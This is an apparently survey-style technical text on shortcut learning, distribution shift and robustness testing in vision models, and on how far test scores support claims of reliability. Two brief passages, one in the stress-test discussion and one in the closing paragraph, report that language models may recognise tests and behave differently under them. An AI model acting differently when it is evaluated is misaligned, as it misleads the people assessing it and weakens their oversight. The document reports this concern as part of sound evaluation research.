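A classifier for cats (+1) and dogs (−1) might have three features. Shape matches the label in 80% of the training photographs. The setting, +1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors, matches it in 90%, and the two features' errors are independent. Darkness is 0 by day and 1 by night, and all the training photographs were taken by day. Whatever the initial weights, the best weights are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for shape and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the setting. The weight on darkness keeps its initial value because darkness is 0 in every training photograph.

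Because the setting has the larger weight, the classifier follows it whenever the two features disagree. If 90% of the cats are outdoors and 90% of the dogs indoors after a shift, accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, with or without pretraining. At night, the initial weights do matter. A random initial weight of 4 on darkness would outweigh the other two features combined, and the classifier would label every animal a cat. A pretrained initial weight of zero on darkness would keep accuracy at 90%.

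The same argument implies that pretraining can help with some shortcuts. Suppose shape and setting always agree in the fine-tuning data and both match the label 90% of the time. The data fixes only the sum of their weights, at 2.20, and the difference between them keeps its starting value. If pretraining has put more weight on shape, the classifier will still follow shape when the setting reverses. Pretraining can therefore determine which cue the classifier follows when the fine-tuning data does not, as with shape and location in the stars-and-moons task. It cannot remove a cue whose weight the data fixes, as in a structural conflict.

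This result assumes the features stay the same, but in a deep network pretraining can improve them. If a pretrained network could detect shape well enough to be right 95% of the time, shape's weight would be ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and the classifier would follow shape despite the bias. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways to test whether pretraining improves robustness. Two of the shifts used only familiar kinds of input. In one, a colour tint matched the class in training but not in testing, and in the other, the frequency of the classes changed. The other two shifts used tints that had never appeared in training and upside-down pictures. Fine-tuned models, including CLIP, had substantial effective robustness on these unfamiliar inputs but almost none on the first two shifts. The results were similar when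 the researchers varied the strength of the bias or the fine-tuning method.

However, if better features raised accuracy both before and after the shift, a pretrained model could move along the line for models trained from scratch, and its effective robustness would stay at zero. The experiments therefore show that pretraining gave no protection against the bias beyond what its higher ordinary accuracy would predict, but it may still have raised accuracy after the shift.

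Results on real pictures mostly agree. Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated 55 pretrained models, the largest of which had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion pictures. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, no model had an effective robustness above 1.8 points. On sketches and renditions, some models had much higher effective robustness, especially on the pictures that looked least like ImageNet.

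The argument also implies that a small fine-tuning dataset may be enough if pretraining supplies the variety and fine-tuning only has to remove the bias. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender to predict hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues edited photographs of women to change only the hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 of the original and edited photographs gave higher effective robustness, measured by accuracy on the group where the model did worst, than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA. All 64 photographs were of women, so the model had to rely on its pretraining to extrapolate to men.

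### Cues that CLIP learned from the web

Using CLIP without fine-tuning avoids biased fine-tuning data, but CLIP may have learned cues from its own pretraining data. Tests built around the weaknesses of ImageNet models could easily miss these cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore built CounterAnimal, a test based on a CLIP model's mistakes, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024).

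They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then kept the classes in which one CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For example, it recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. The final test has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs on backgrounds where the model was more accurate and 5,926 on backgrounds where it was less accurate.

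The table shows some of the other models Wang and colleagues tested. ViT stands for vision transformer, a type of network, and B, L and bigG mark increasing sizes.

| Model | Training pictures | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
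| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

For the ViT-B/16, training on five times as much data of the same kind reduced the drop by only about a point. Bigger networks and better-filtered data helped more. Wang and colleagues use a mathematical model of CLIP's training to explain why scale alone may not be enough. If images captioned with an animal's name often share a background, matching that background to the name lowers the loss, so CLIP learns to do it. Their experiments with artificially coloured backgrounds support this. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss did not make models meaningfully more robust to the colour cue than ordinary fine-tuning did, even when the captions named the colour.

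Wang and colleagues also report that ImageNet models are more robust on this test than CLIP models. The comparison favours the ImageNet models because the test contains only classes on which a CLIP model did badly. It shows that the two kinds of model have different weaknesses, but not which relies more on shortcuts overall.

It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. A vulture photographed against the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded, so the two groups differ in more than their backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal from its background and found that two of the CLIP models still had drops of about 10 and 6 points, so reliance on the background cannot fully explain the drops in those models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked groups of related pixels to see which ones affected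 CLIP's answers, and attributed the errors mainly to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species.

Waterbirds avoids this difficulty because the bird stays the same when the background changes. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land. So CLIP does use backgrounds, even if the CounterAnimal results exaggerate how much.

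CLIP also has weaknesses that an ordinary classifier does not. *From What to How* (2025) found over 220 failure cases in CLIP models. The models resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers, but were much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with text in images. Larger versions did better. Learning from captions may therefore have weakened one kind of shortcut while introducing others.

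### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied watermarks, the faint text that some websites print over pictures. Adding a watermark, which does not change the object in the picture, lowered the accuracy of the models they tested by an average of 10.7 percentage points. A picture can contain several such cues at once, and they found that training a model to ignore one shortcut could make it rely more on another.

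Gradient starvation is one possible explanation for this. Take a linear classifier in which shape, background and watermark always match the label in training but have sizes 1, 2 and 3. As in the earlier example with two features, each feature's contribution to the total grows with the square of its size. When the total reaches 5, shape contributes 0.36, the background 1.43 and the watermark 3.21. If a developer randomises the watermarks and retrains from the start, the watermark's contribution stays near zero, so the other two must grow further to reach 5, with shape contributing 1 and the background 4.

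The new classifier no longer depends on the watermark, so a stress test for watermarks would have shown an improvement. But the new classifier fails when the background is reversed, because its total is 1 − 4 = −3. The old classifier's total would have been 0.36 − 1.43 + 3.21 = 2.14, which still gives the right answer as long as the watermark is right.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real datasets contain several shortcuts and that any set of corrective edits covers only some of them. An algorithm cannot always find the rest from the training data, because two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature will stay reliable. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) found it still unclear how to reduce shortcuts when developers pretrain on general data and fine-tune on a smaller set. Another survey,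 *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), raises the same difficulty for language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights.

### Newer vision-language models

Since CLIP, developers have built models that give written answers to questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 of these models on questions where a prominent cue points to the wrong answer, such as a question about the weather in a sunny scene that contains an umbrella.

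The researchers started with 11,225 mistakes that GPT-4o had made on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 as possibly caused by a spurious cue, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. For each question, the researchers then generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the question if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points. This left 124 questions, on which random guessing would score 40.7%.

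| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

GPT-4o scored low on the original pictures partly because the researchers chose ones it had already got wrong once. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini are more informative because the researchers did not use these models to choose the questions. All three still scored below the guessing rate on the original pictures, which suggests that many of the same cues mislead different companies' models. The comparison with ordinary questions probably overstates the effect of the cues, because questions that GPT-4o got wrong are likely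 to be harder in other ways too.

Warning the models about spurious features helped, raising GPT-4o's score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9% in a separate run, but that is still about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning helped much more. Yang and colleagues trained the Llama model on generated pictures for some of the cues and tested it on other cues. Its accuracy on original pictures rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%.

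Yang and colleagues interpret this as a general skill of avoiding shortcuts, and suggest that ordinary accuracy fell because some of it had depended on shortcuts. A less encouraging possibility is that the models learned to avoid the most obvious answer, since the answer the cue suggests is wrong in every fine-tuning example. That rule would also work on unseen cues but would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced the drop in ordinary accuracy but did not eliminate it. The Llama model then scored 71.2% on the original pictures and 64.7% on ordinary questions. Testing the fine-tuned models on the generated pictures without the cue would help distinguish the two explanations.

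These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores cannot be used to judge how the best models of 2026 would perform. But newer models can still use shortcuts, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer many questions about images without being given the images.

Models that have seen sketches in training now make far fewer errors on them, and unusual photographs of familiar objects also cause fewer errors than before. Larger CLIP models trained on better data rely less on backgrounds. Their accuracy drops by about 10 points on CounterAnimal, compared with 20 or more for other CLIP models, but every CLIP model in the CounterAnimal study relied on backgrounds to some extent.

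### Has the shortcut gone, or has the test become familiar?

A model may pass an old stress test because it no longer relies on the cue, or because its training data now includes pictures like those in the test. To separate these explanations, researchers can measure the cue's effect at different distances from the training data. For pictures whose closest match in the training data has similarity *s*, let

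G(s) = accuracy when the cue fits the label − accuracy when it does not.

Suppose two models both score 85% on familiar pictures where the cue points to the right answer and 83% on those where it points to the wrong one. A test using only familiar pictures would rate them equally. On unfamiliar pictures, the first model scores 60% and 58%, while the second scores 60% and 35%. The first model is less accurate on new pictures but still does not depend much on the cue. The second has learned the right answers for familiar exceptions but relies on the cue elsewhere.

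This comparison works only if the object stays the same when the cue changes, as in Waterbirds. Otherwise, differences in pose and size could produce the gap. The pictures must also include combinations missing from the training data, such as a well-known animal in a well-known setting where nobody has photographed it. If a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders cannot calculate how similar the test pictures are to it, but they can take new photographs in matched pairs and keep them offline so that later models do not train on them.

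Companies can also repeat Mayilvahanan and colleagues' 2024 experiment by training one model with a category of pictures and another without it. If only the first model does well on that category, the original success came from familiarity. Training a leading model twice would be very expensive, but a much smaller pair of models might be enough, because the effect in that experiment was stable across a fourteenfold range of dataset sizes.

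## What a test score can contribute to a claim of reliability

Someone who sells or approves a model usually needs a claim about how often it will fail in use, for example that it will miss fewer than one tumour in a thousand. A good held-out score looks like evidence for such a claim, but there is an argument that it is not enough:

1. The guarantee that comes with a held-out score covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test set.
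2. Training returns one of many models that could have earned the same score.
3. Those models behave differently on some inputs that deployment will contain.
4. Nobody can list those inputs in advance and work out how common each kind will be.

If all four premises are true, the score gives a lower limit on the failure rate in use but no useful upper limit. The lower limit holds because the model will make its usual errors on inputs that resemble the test data. The score can therefore be a good reason to reject a model, but not a sufficient reason to trust one.

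### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a model passes every one of *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, a tester can rule out every failure rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate left is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. This is much tighter than Hoeffding's bound, which has to hold for any score. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.047%, and a claim of fewer than one failure in a million would need three million tests without any.

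The 0.03% limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. If 1% of the inputs in deployment are of a new kind, the model might fail on all of them, so the limit on its overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.03% + 1%, or about 1.03%. That is about 34 times as high, and testing more inputs of the old kind would hardly reduce it.

One response is to draw the test cases from deployment. A hospital could run a model on its next 10,000 patients without showing doctors the results, then compare the model's answers with the final diagnoses. The rule of three would then apply to the hospital's own patients, so this is much better evidence than a test on a random split of an old dataset.

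However, the result covers only the period of the trial, and the hospital may later buy a new scanner. The tests also may not be independent. If one fault in a scanner's settings would spoil 100 pictures in a row, 10,000 pictures are closer to 100 independent tests, which support an upper limit of only about 3% on the failure rate. Like accuracy, the rule counts every failure equally, however serious.

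### Whether it matters which model training returns

Copies of one network trained with different seeds sometimes behave almost alike. For example, copies of ResNet-50 differed little on photographs of objects in unusual settings. This weakens the claim that models with equal test scores will differ in deployment, but it doesn't show that the score predicts how they will behave there. If every copy has learned the same shortcut, they will all fail in the same cases despite their high held-out scores.

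*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a small network trained on tissue images from two hospitals in the Camelyon17 collection, chosen so that 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the tumours from the other. The network scored 99.0% on validation images with the same imbalance. On a test set with equal numbers of healthy and tumour images from each hospital, it scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst of the four groups. The researchers created the imbalance on purpose, so a gap this large may not be typical.

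The regular trends across models are a more serious objection, because they mean that a test score is informative about performance on new inputs. But they are a better basis for choosing between models with clearly different scores than for promising a particular failure rate. In the OODSelect experiments, models with higher scores tended to do worse on a large group of chest X-rays.

How much models with the same test score differ also depends on the distribution shift, and developers cannot tell from the score alone. They therefore need another way to find the relevant inputs, and researchers have proposed several.

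### Tests built around a promise

D'Amour and colleagues borrow the idea of a contract, an explicit statement of how a model should behave that a test could show it breaks. An ordinary held-out test checks one contract, which covers average performance on future data from the same source. Stress tests, of which D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds, check other contracts, such as "the diagnosis does not depend on the make of the scanner".

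| Stress test | What testers do | Example | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Divide an ordinary test set by some feature and compare the groups | Accuracy for each skin type | Somebody recorded the feature, and each group is large enough |
| Shifted | Measure average performance on data that differs in a chosen way | Pictures from a new type of camera | The chosen difference resembles one that deployment will bring |
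| Contrastive | Change one thing in an input and see how the output changes | Swapping "he" and "she" in a sentence | They know how the right answer should respond to the change |

Stratified tests are usually weakest for small groups. If a model has no failures in a test of 10,000 patients, 30 of whom have a rare skin condition, the result only rules out failure rates above about 10% for that condition. Shifted tests give an average, so they can show that something is wrong without showing what. Contrastive tests are more specific because they compare an input with an edited version of itself, but the edited version may be something no user would supply.

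Each kind of test also depends on someone having thought of the right feature. D'Amour and colleagues call good coverage of possible failures a major challenge, partly because success on one stress test is often a poor predictor of success on another. Covering combinations of conditions also takes many tests. If ten yes-or-no conditions might matter, such as whether the patient is a child or the scanner is portable, there are 1,024 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each takes about 300 failure-free tests per combination, or roughly 307,000 in total, and an eleventh condition would double that total.

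Which combinations matter depends on the application, so testers need to understand it to choose them. A model that predicts medical risk, for example, may have to work across years, demographic groups and hospital routines. D'Amour and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers develop good practices for building stress tests instead of settling on a standard set. This seems right, although custom tests make it harder to compare one company's model with another's. If a language model can recognise tests, even a well-chosen stress test may measure only how the model behaves when tested.

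### Looking for cues in the data

Developers can also search the dataset for possible shortcuts before training a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called G-AUDIT. It uses attributes recorded for each example, such as the patient's age or the year of the picture, and evaluates each attribute in two ways.

Utility measures how much an attribute *A* reveals about the label *Y*. It is based on the mutual information

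MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Detectability measures how well a model could recover the attribute from the input. To estimate it, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the picture or text, then calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both numbers are high. A patient's postcode might predict a disease, but an image model cannot use it unless the picture somehow reveals it.

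A network could guess an attribute such as age from the signs of a disease if the disease is more common in old patients. When the label, here the diagnosis, affects the image, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate network for each diagnosis, so that the disease no longer helps to predict age. They do not do this when the image affects the label, because it could create a false association. For example, suppose injury and infection are unrelated but either can kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had infections, so looking only at deaths would make the two seem connected.

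The researchers applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the picture | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
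| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most suspicious attributes were unrelated to the patient. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, yet a network could still recover the original image height, probably because it correlates with a particular camera or clinic. A check limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed this. Skin colour had a utility of zero, which means it was not a useful shortcut in this dataset. A model could still be less accurate for some skin colours than others, and checking for that requires a stratified test.

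Utilities of about 0.05 look small, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much harm attributes with such utilities could do. They added an artificial marker to the pictures, linked it to the diagnosis with a chosen strength and trained a model. Then they reversed the link in the test pictures. When the marker's utility matched that of the most suspicious attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. They treat this as an approximate worst case, because the marker was fully visible to the model and the reversal was complete. However, the estimate covers one attribute at a time, and a real dataset may contain several cues that change together.

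An audit alone cannot show which attributes are illegitimate, and Drenkow and colleagues accept that experts have to judge this. In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, the audit found that a model predicting death could easily detect whether a patient was on a ventilator and whether a temperature reading was missing. Being on a ventilator is a sign of severe illness, so a doctor would use it too, but a missing reading may reflect only the ward's routine.

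They also suggest that G-AUDIT would have automatically found cues that other researchers discovered by hand, such as chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs. That is true only if someone had recorded which X-rays showed a tube, because the method ranks the attributes it is given and does not find new ones.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is meant to find cues that nobody has recorded. It makes a heatmap for each picture, showing which regions influenced a trained model, and groups similar heatmaps. If one group highlights a watermark and another highlights faces, the model probably uses two rules. In the reproducibility study, SpRAy found a black bar across a few Camelyon17 images, a cue the researchers had not planned. But in that dataset it missed the intended cue, the difference in colour between the two hospitals. It also could not separate faces by gender and often grouped them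 by background colour instead. Fully automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so the researchers had to pick out groups by eye. On one dataset, only 20% of the pictures they placed in a rare group belonged there.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

New inputs are often easy to collect but expensive to label. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate a model's accuracy on such inputs without labelling them. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence, uses labelled held-out data to set a threshold on the model's confidence. If the model scores 95% on the held-out data, the threshold is the level that its confidence exceeds on 95% of those examples. If its confidence exceeds the same threshold on 88% of the new inputs, the estimated accuracy on them is 88%.

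Garg and colleagues estimated models' accuracy on unlabelled data that included artificial corruptions, newly collected versions of old datasets and unfamiliar subgroups. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. A hospital could use such an estimate as an early warning that a model's accuracy has fallen, without waiting for diagnoses.

The method assumes that confidence relates to correctness in much the same way before and after the shift. Shortcuts can break this assumption. A model that tells cows from camels by the background alone might be right 90% of the time. If the usual backgrounds are swapped but just as clear, the model will be as confident as before, so the method will still estimate 90% accuracy when the true accuracy is 10%.

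A different approach compares several models. Baek and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when models' accuracies before and after a shift follow a straight line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels. Suppose pairs of networks agree on 92% of held-out inputs and 82% of the new ones, a fall of about 0.49 on the probit scale. If the line has a slope of 1, a model with 95% held-out accuracy should then score about 88% on the new inputs.

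This depends on the networks making different mistakes. Nearly all the copies of BERT followed the same two superficial rules on the HANS test, so they would often have agreed on the wrong answer there. A method that uses only the inputs also cannot detect a change in labelling, such as a looser standard for pneumonia at another hospital. Estimates made without labels are therefore useful for deciding where to collect labels first, but a claim about safety still needs the labels.

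### Training the shortcut away

Removing shortcuts during training would reduce the need to predict every failure. The most direct way to do this is to balance the data. Developers group the examples by label and cue, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and give each group equal weight. The background then no longer predicts the animal, so the model gains no benefit from relying on it.

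Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, goes further and concentrates on the group where the model does worst. In place of the average loss, it minimises

max R_g(f), over all groups g,

where R_g(f) is the average loss of model *f* on group *g*. A large network can satisfy this by memorising the few cows on sand, so developers usually combine it with strong limits on the size of the weights, or stop training early.

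Last-layer retraining on balanced data, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes much less compute, but it works only if the network still encodes the intended feature. According to the reproducibility study, Kirichenko and colleagues got results similar to Group DRO's with a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data.

Other methods use data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and favour features that have the same relation to the label in all of them. In principle, nobody has to name the cue as long as it varies between environments, but the gains have been hard to reproduce. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common set of tests, and found that such methods did not beat carefully tuned ordinary training on it. According to the reproducibility study, independent comparisons in general have had mixed results.

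It then ran its own comparison under hard conditions. Most of its datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the rarest groups had eight training images each. The table gives accuracy averaged over the groups, so rare groups count as much as common ones. Every method except the one in the last column was given each image's true group.

| Task and cue | No correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Penalty on the cue | Edited pictures |
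|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumours, hospital linked to both labels | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumours, hospital linked to one label | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The "penalty on the cue" is RR-ClArC, a method that finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue, then penalises the network for responding to it. The last column shows Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which edits each picture just enough to change the model's answer. A teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If only the watermark changed, the edited picture keeps its old label and is added to the training data.

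Most corrections helped, but none worked well on every dataset. The experimental setup also favoured some methods and disadvantaged others. Last-layer retraining normally uses fresh data, but here it reused training images. On most datasets it had only 32, and the network usually classified them all correctly already, so there was almost no error left to learn from. It did much better on the follicles, where it had 372. The teacher that judged the edited pictures was another network trained on balanced data, so it had already avoided the shortcut. In practice, a human expert would have to take its place. When the method that used this teacher failed on one of the tumour datasets, the researchers could not find out why, because they could not tell whether the edited tissue looked realistic.

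Choosing among corrected models was also difficult because the validation sets usually had only two images from each rare group. A model that is right on half of such images has a 25% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 settings that each produce a model like this, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect on the rare group is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. This problem was worst for methods with many settings to adjust. The study used one small type of network and one main cue per dataset, so it is better evidence of how hard correction is with scarce data than of which method is best.

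### Who has to know the shortcut

Most of these methods work only if someone has already identified the cue. Group DRO needs the cue labelled in every training and validation image, while last-layer retraining and the penalty method need labels for some of the images. Counterfactual editing doesn't need these labels, but the teacher must recognise that an edit changed only something irrelevant.

Some methods aim to avoid the need for group labels by treating the examples that a first model gets wrong as a substitute for the rare groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out that developers of these methods have still used group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Gourabathina and colleagues withheld the labels, two well-known methods of this kind did substantially worse than ordinary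 training on the rarest groups in a registry of heart patients.

An incomplete list of groups can also do harm. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that optimising for the known groups gives no direct control over a group left off the list. For example, a developer who knows about only two groups, each with 45% of the patients, and optimises for them has no direct control over how the model performs on a third group with the remaining 10%.

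| Model | Error, first group | Error, second group | Error, unlisted group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 10% | 14.5% |
| B | 15% | 15% | 40% | 17.5% |

Ordinary training would select model A, which has the lower average error. Group DRO would select B, because its worst error on the known groups is 15% instead of 20%, but the unlisted patients would then face four times as many errors as under A. The proof shows only that such cases can occur. The relevant groups can also change after training. During the COVID-19 pandemic, new variants and vaccination created groups of patients that nobody could have listed at the start.

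Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method for correcting a trained model without group labels. It gives more weight to examples for which the model assigned a low probability to the right answer, and looks for the few directions in the model's internal features along which those examples vary most. It then learns a small correction restricted to these directions. The method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. Compared with ordinary training, it raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 points, from 72.1%, on one set of intensive-care records and by 0.9 points on the heart registry.

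These results come from the team that designed the method, so they need independent confirmation. The method also needs examples of the failure in its data. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, the data contains no mistakes on cows on sand for the method to correct. Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another, so developers have to repeat their stress tests after each correction. Even when mitigation improves a model, the model can still fail more often in deployment than it did on the held-out test.

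### From a score to a case for safety

The claim that nobody can list every relevant input is true, but a developer may not need a complete list. Suppose that the listed kinds of input make up shares w₁, w₂ and so on of those in use, that tests limit the failure rate on each kind to u₁, u₂ and so on, and that a share w₀ is of kinds nobody listed. Then

failure rate in use ≤ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₀.

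An ordinary held-out test gives one of the *u* terms, and stress tests give others. The last term is the share of unlisted inputs, because the model might fail on all of them.

Suppose tests show that a model fails on at most 0.1% of each listed kind of X-ray, but 2% of the X-rays in use are of other kinds. The overall failure rate could then be as high as about 2.1%, and better performance on the listed kinds would barely lower that maximum. If the hospital's software cuts the unlisted share to 0.1% by rejecting X-rays from unlisted scanners and patients outside the approved age range, the maximum falls to about 0.2%. Restricting where people use a model can therefore strengthen a claim of reliability more than improving the model.

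The hard part is showing that only a small share of inputs falls outside the list. A silent trial helps, because if none of 3,000 inputs does, the share is probably below 0.1%. But reviewers can only notice differences they know how to look for, so they may miss a subtle change in how technicians process the images, even though they could easily detect a new scanner from its records.

Safety engineers disagree about whether evidence of this kind can ever be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that traditional assurance requires thoroughly understanding how critical components behave, and that this is not feasible for machine learning. They would place as little trust as possible in the learned component and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can verify, such as a conventional program that stops a vehicle when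 an obstacle is too close.

Others would rely on tests of the model itself if the tests fit its use. Examples are the custom stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues recommend and the local checks on later patients that Futoma and colleagues want. A developer following this approach would first test the model on old records, then run a silent trial, then let doctors use the model under supervision, and widen its use only as results come in.

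Which view is more convincing depends largely on what failure rate is acceptable in the application. A tool that helps a doctor decide which scans to read first might be acceptable with one serious error in 1,000 cases, and a trial of a few thousand patients can test that. Under aviation rules, a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. No staged trial can provide that many hours, so Bloomfield and Rushby's position is much stronger for aviation.

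Guards have a similar but smaller problem. If a model fails once in 1,000 cases and a guard misses one failure in 1,000, the two together fail once in a million only if the guard does not tend to miss the cases that confuse the model. Fog, for example, could blind both a camera and the obstacle detector meant to catch its mistakes. A guard that uses a different kind of sensor is therefore more persuasive than a second network trained on the same pictures.

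The European Union's AI Act is closer to the staged approach. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to test each system against measures and thresholds set in advance to suit its intended purpose. They will also have to state in the instructions the accuracy users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and keep monitoring the system after release. The Act sets no general limit on failure rates, so a provider still has to argue that its tests match the intended use. A held-out score from a random split would be weak support for that argument if the hospitals that buy the system use different scanners from those that produced the test data.

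Intended use is much harder to define for general-purpose models. People ask the same model to write software, explain a blood test and plan a holiday, so a large share of inputs may fall outside any list of intended uses, and that share will change as users find new applications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how such systems behave in use. It also reports that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A company can still make a narrower claim, such as that a model reliably answers billing questions for one bank, and test it on a sample of questions from that bank's customers.
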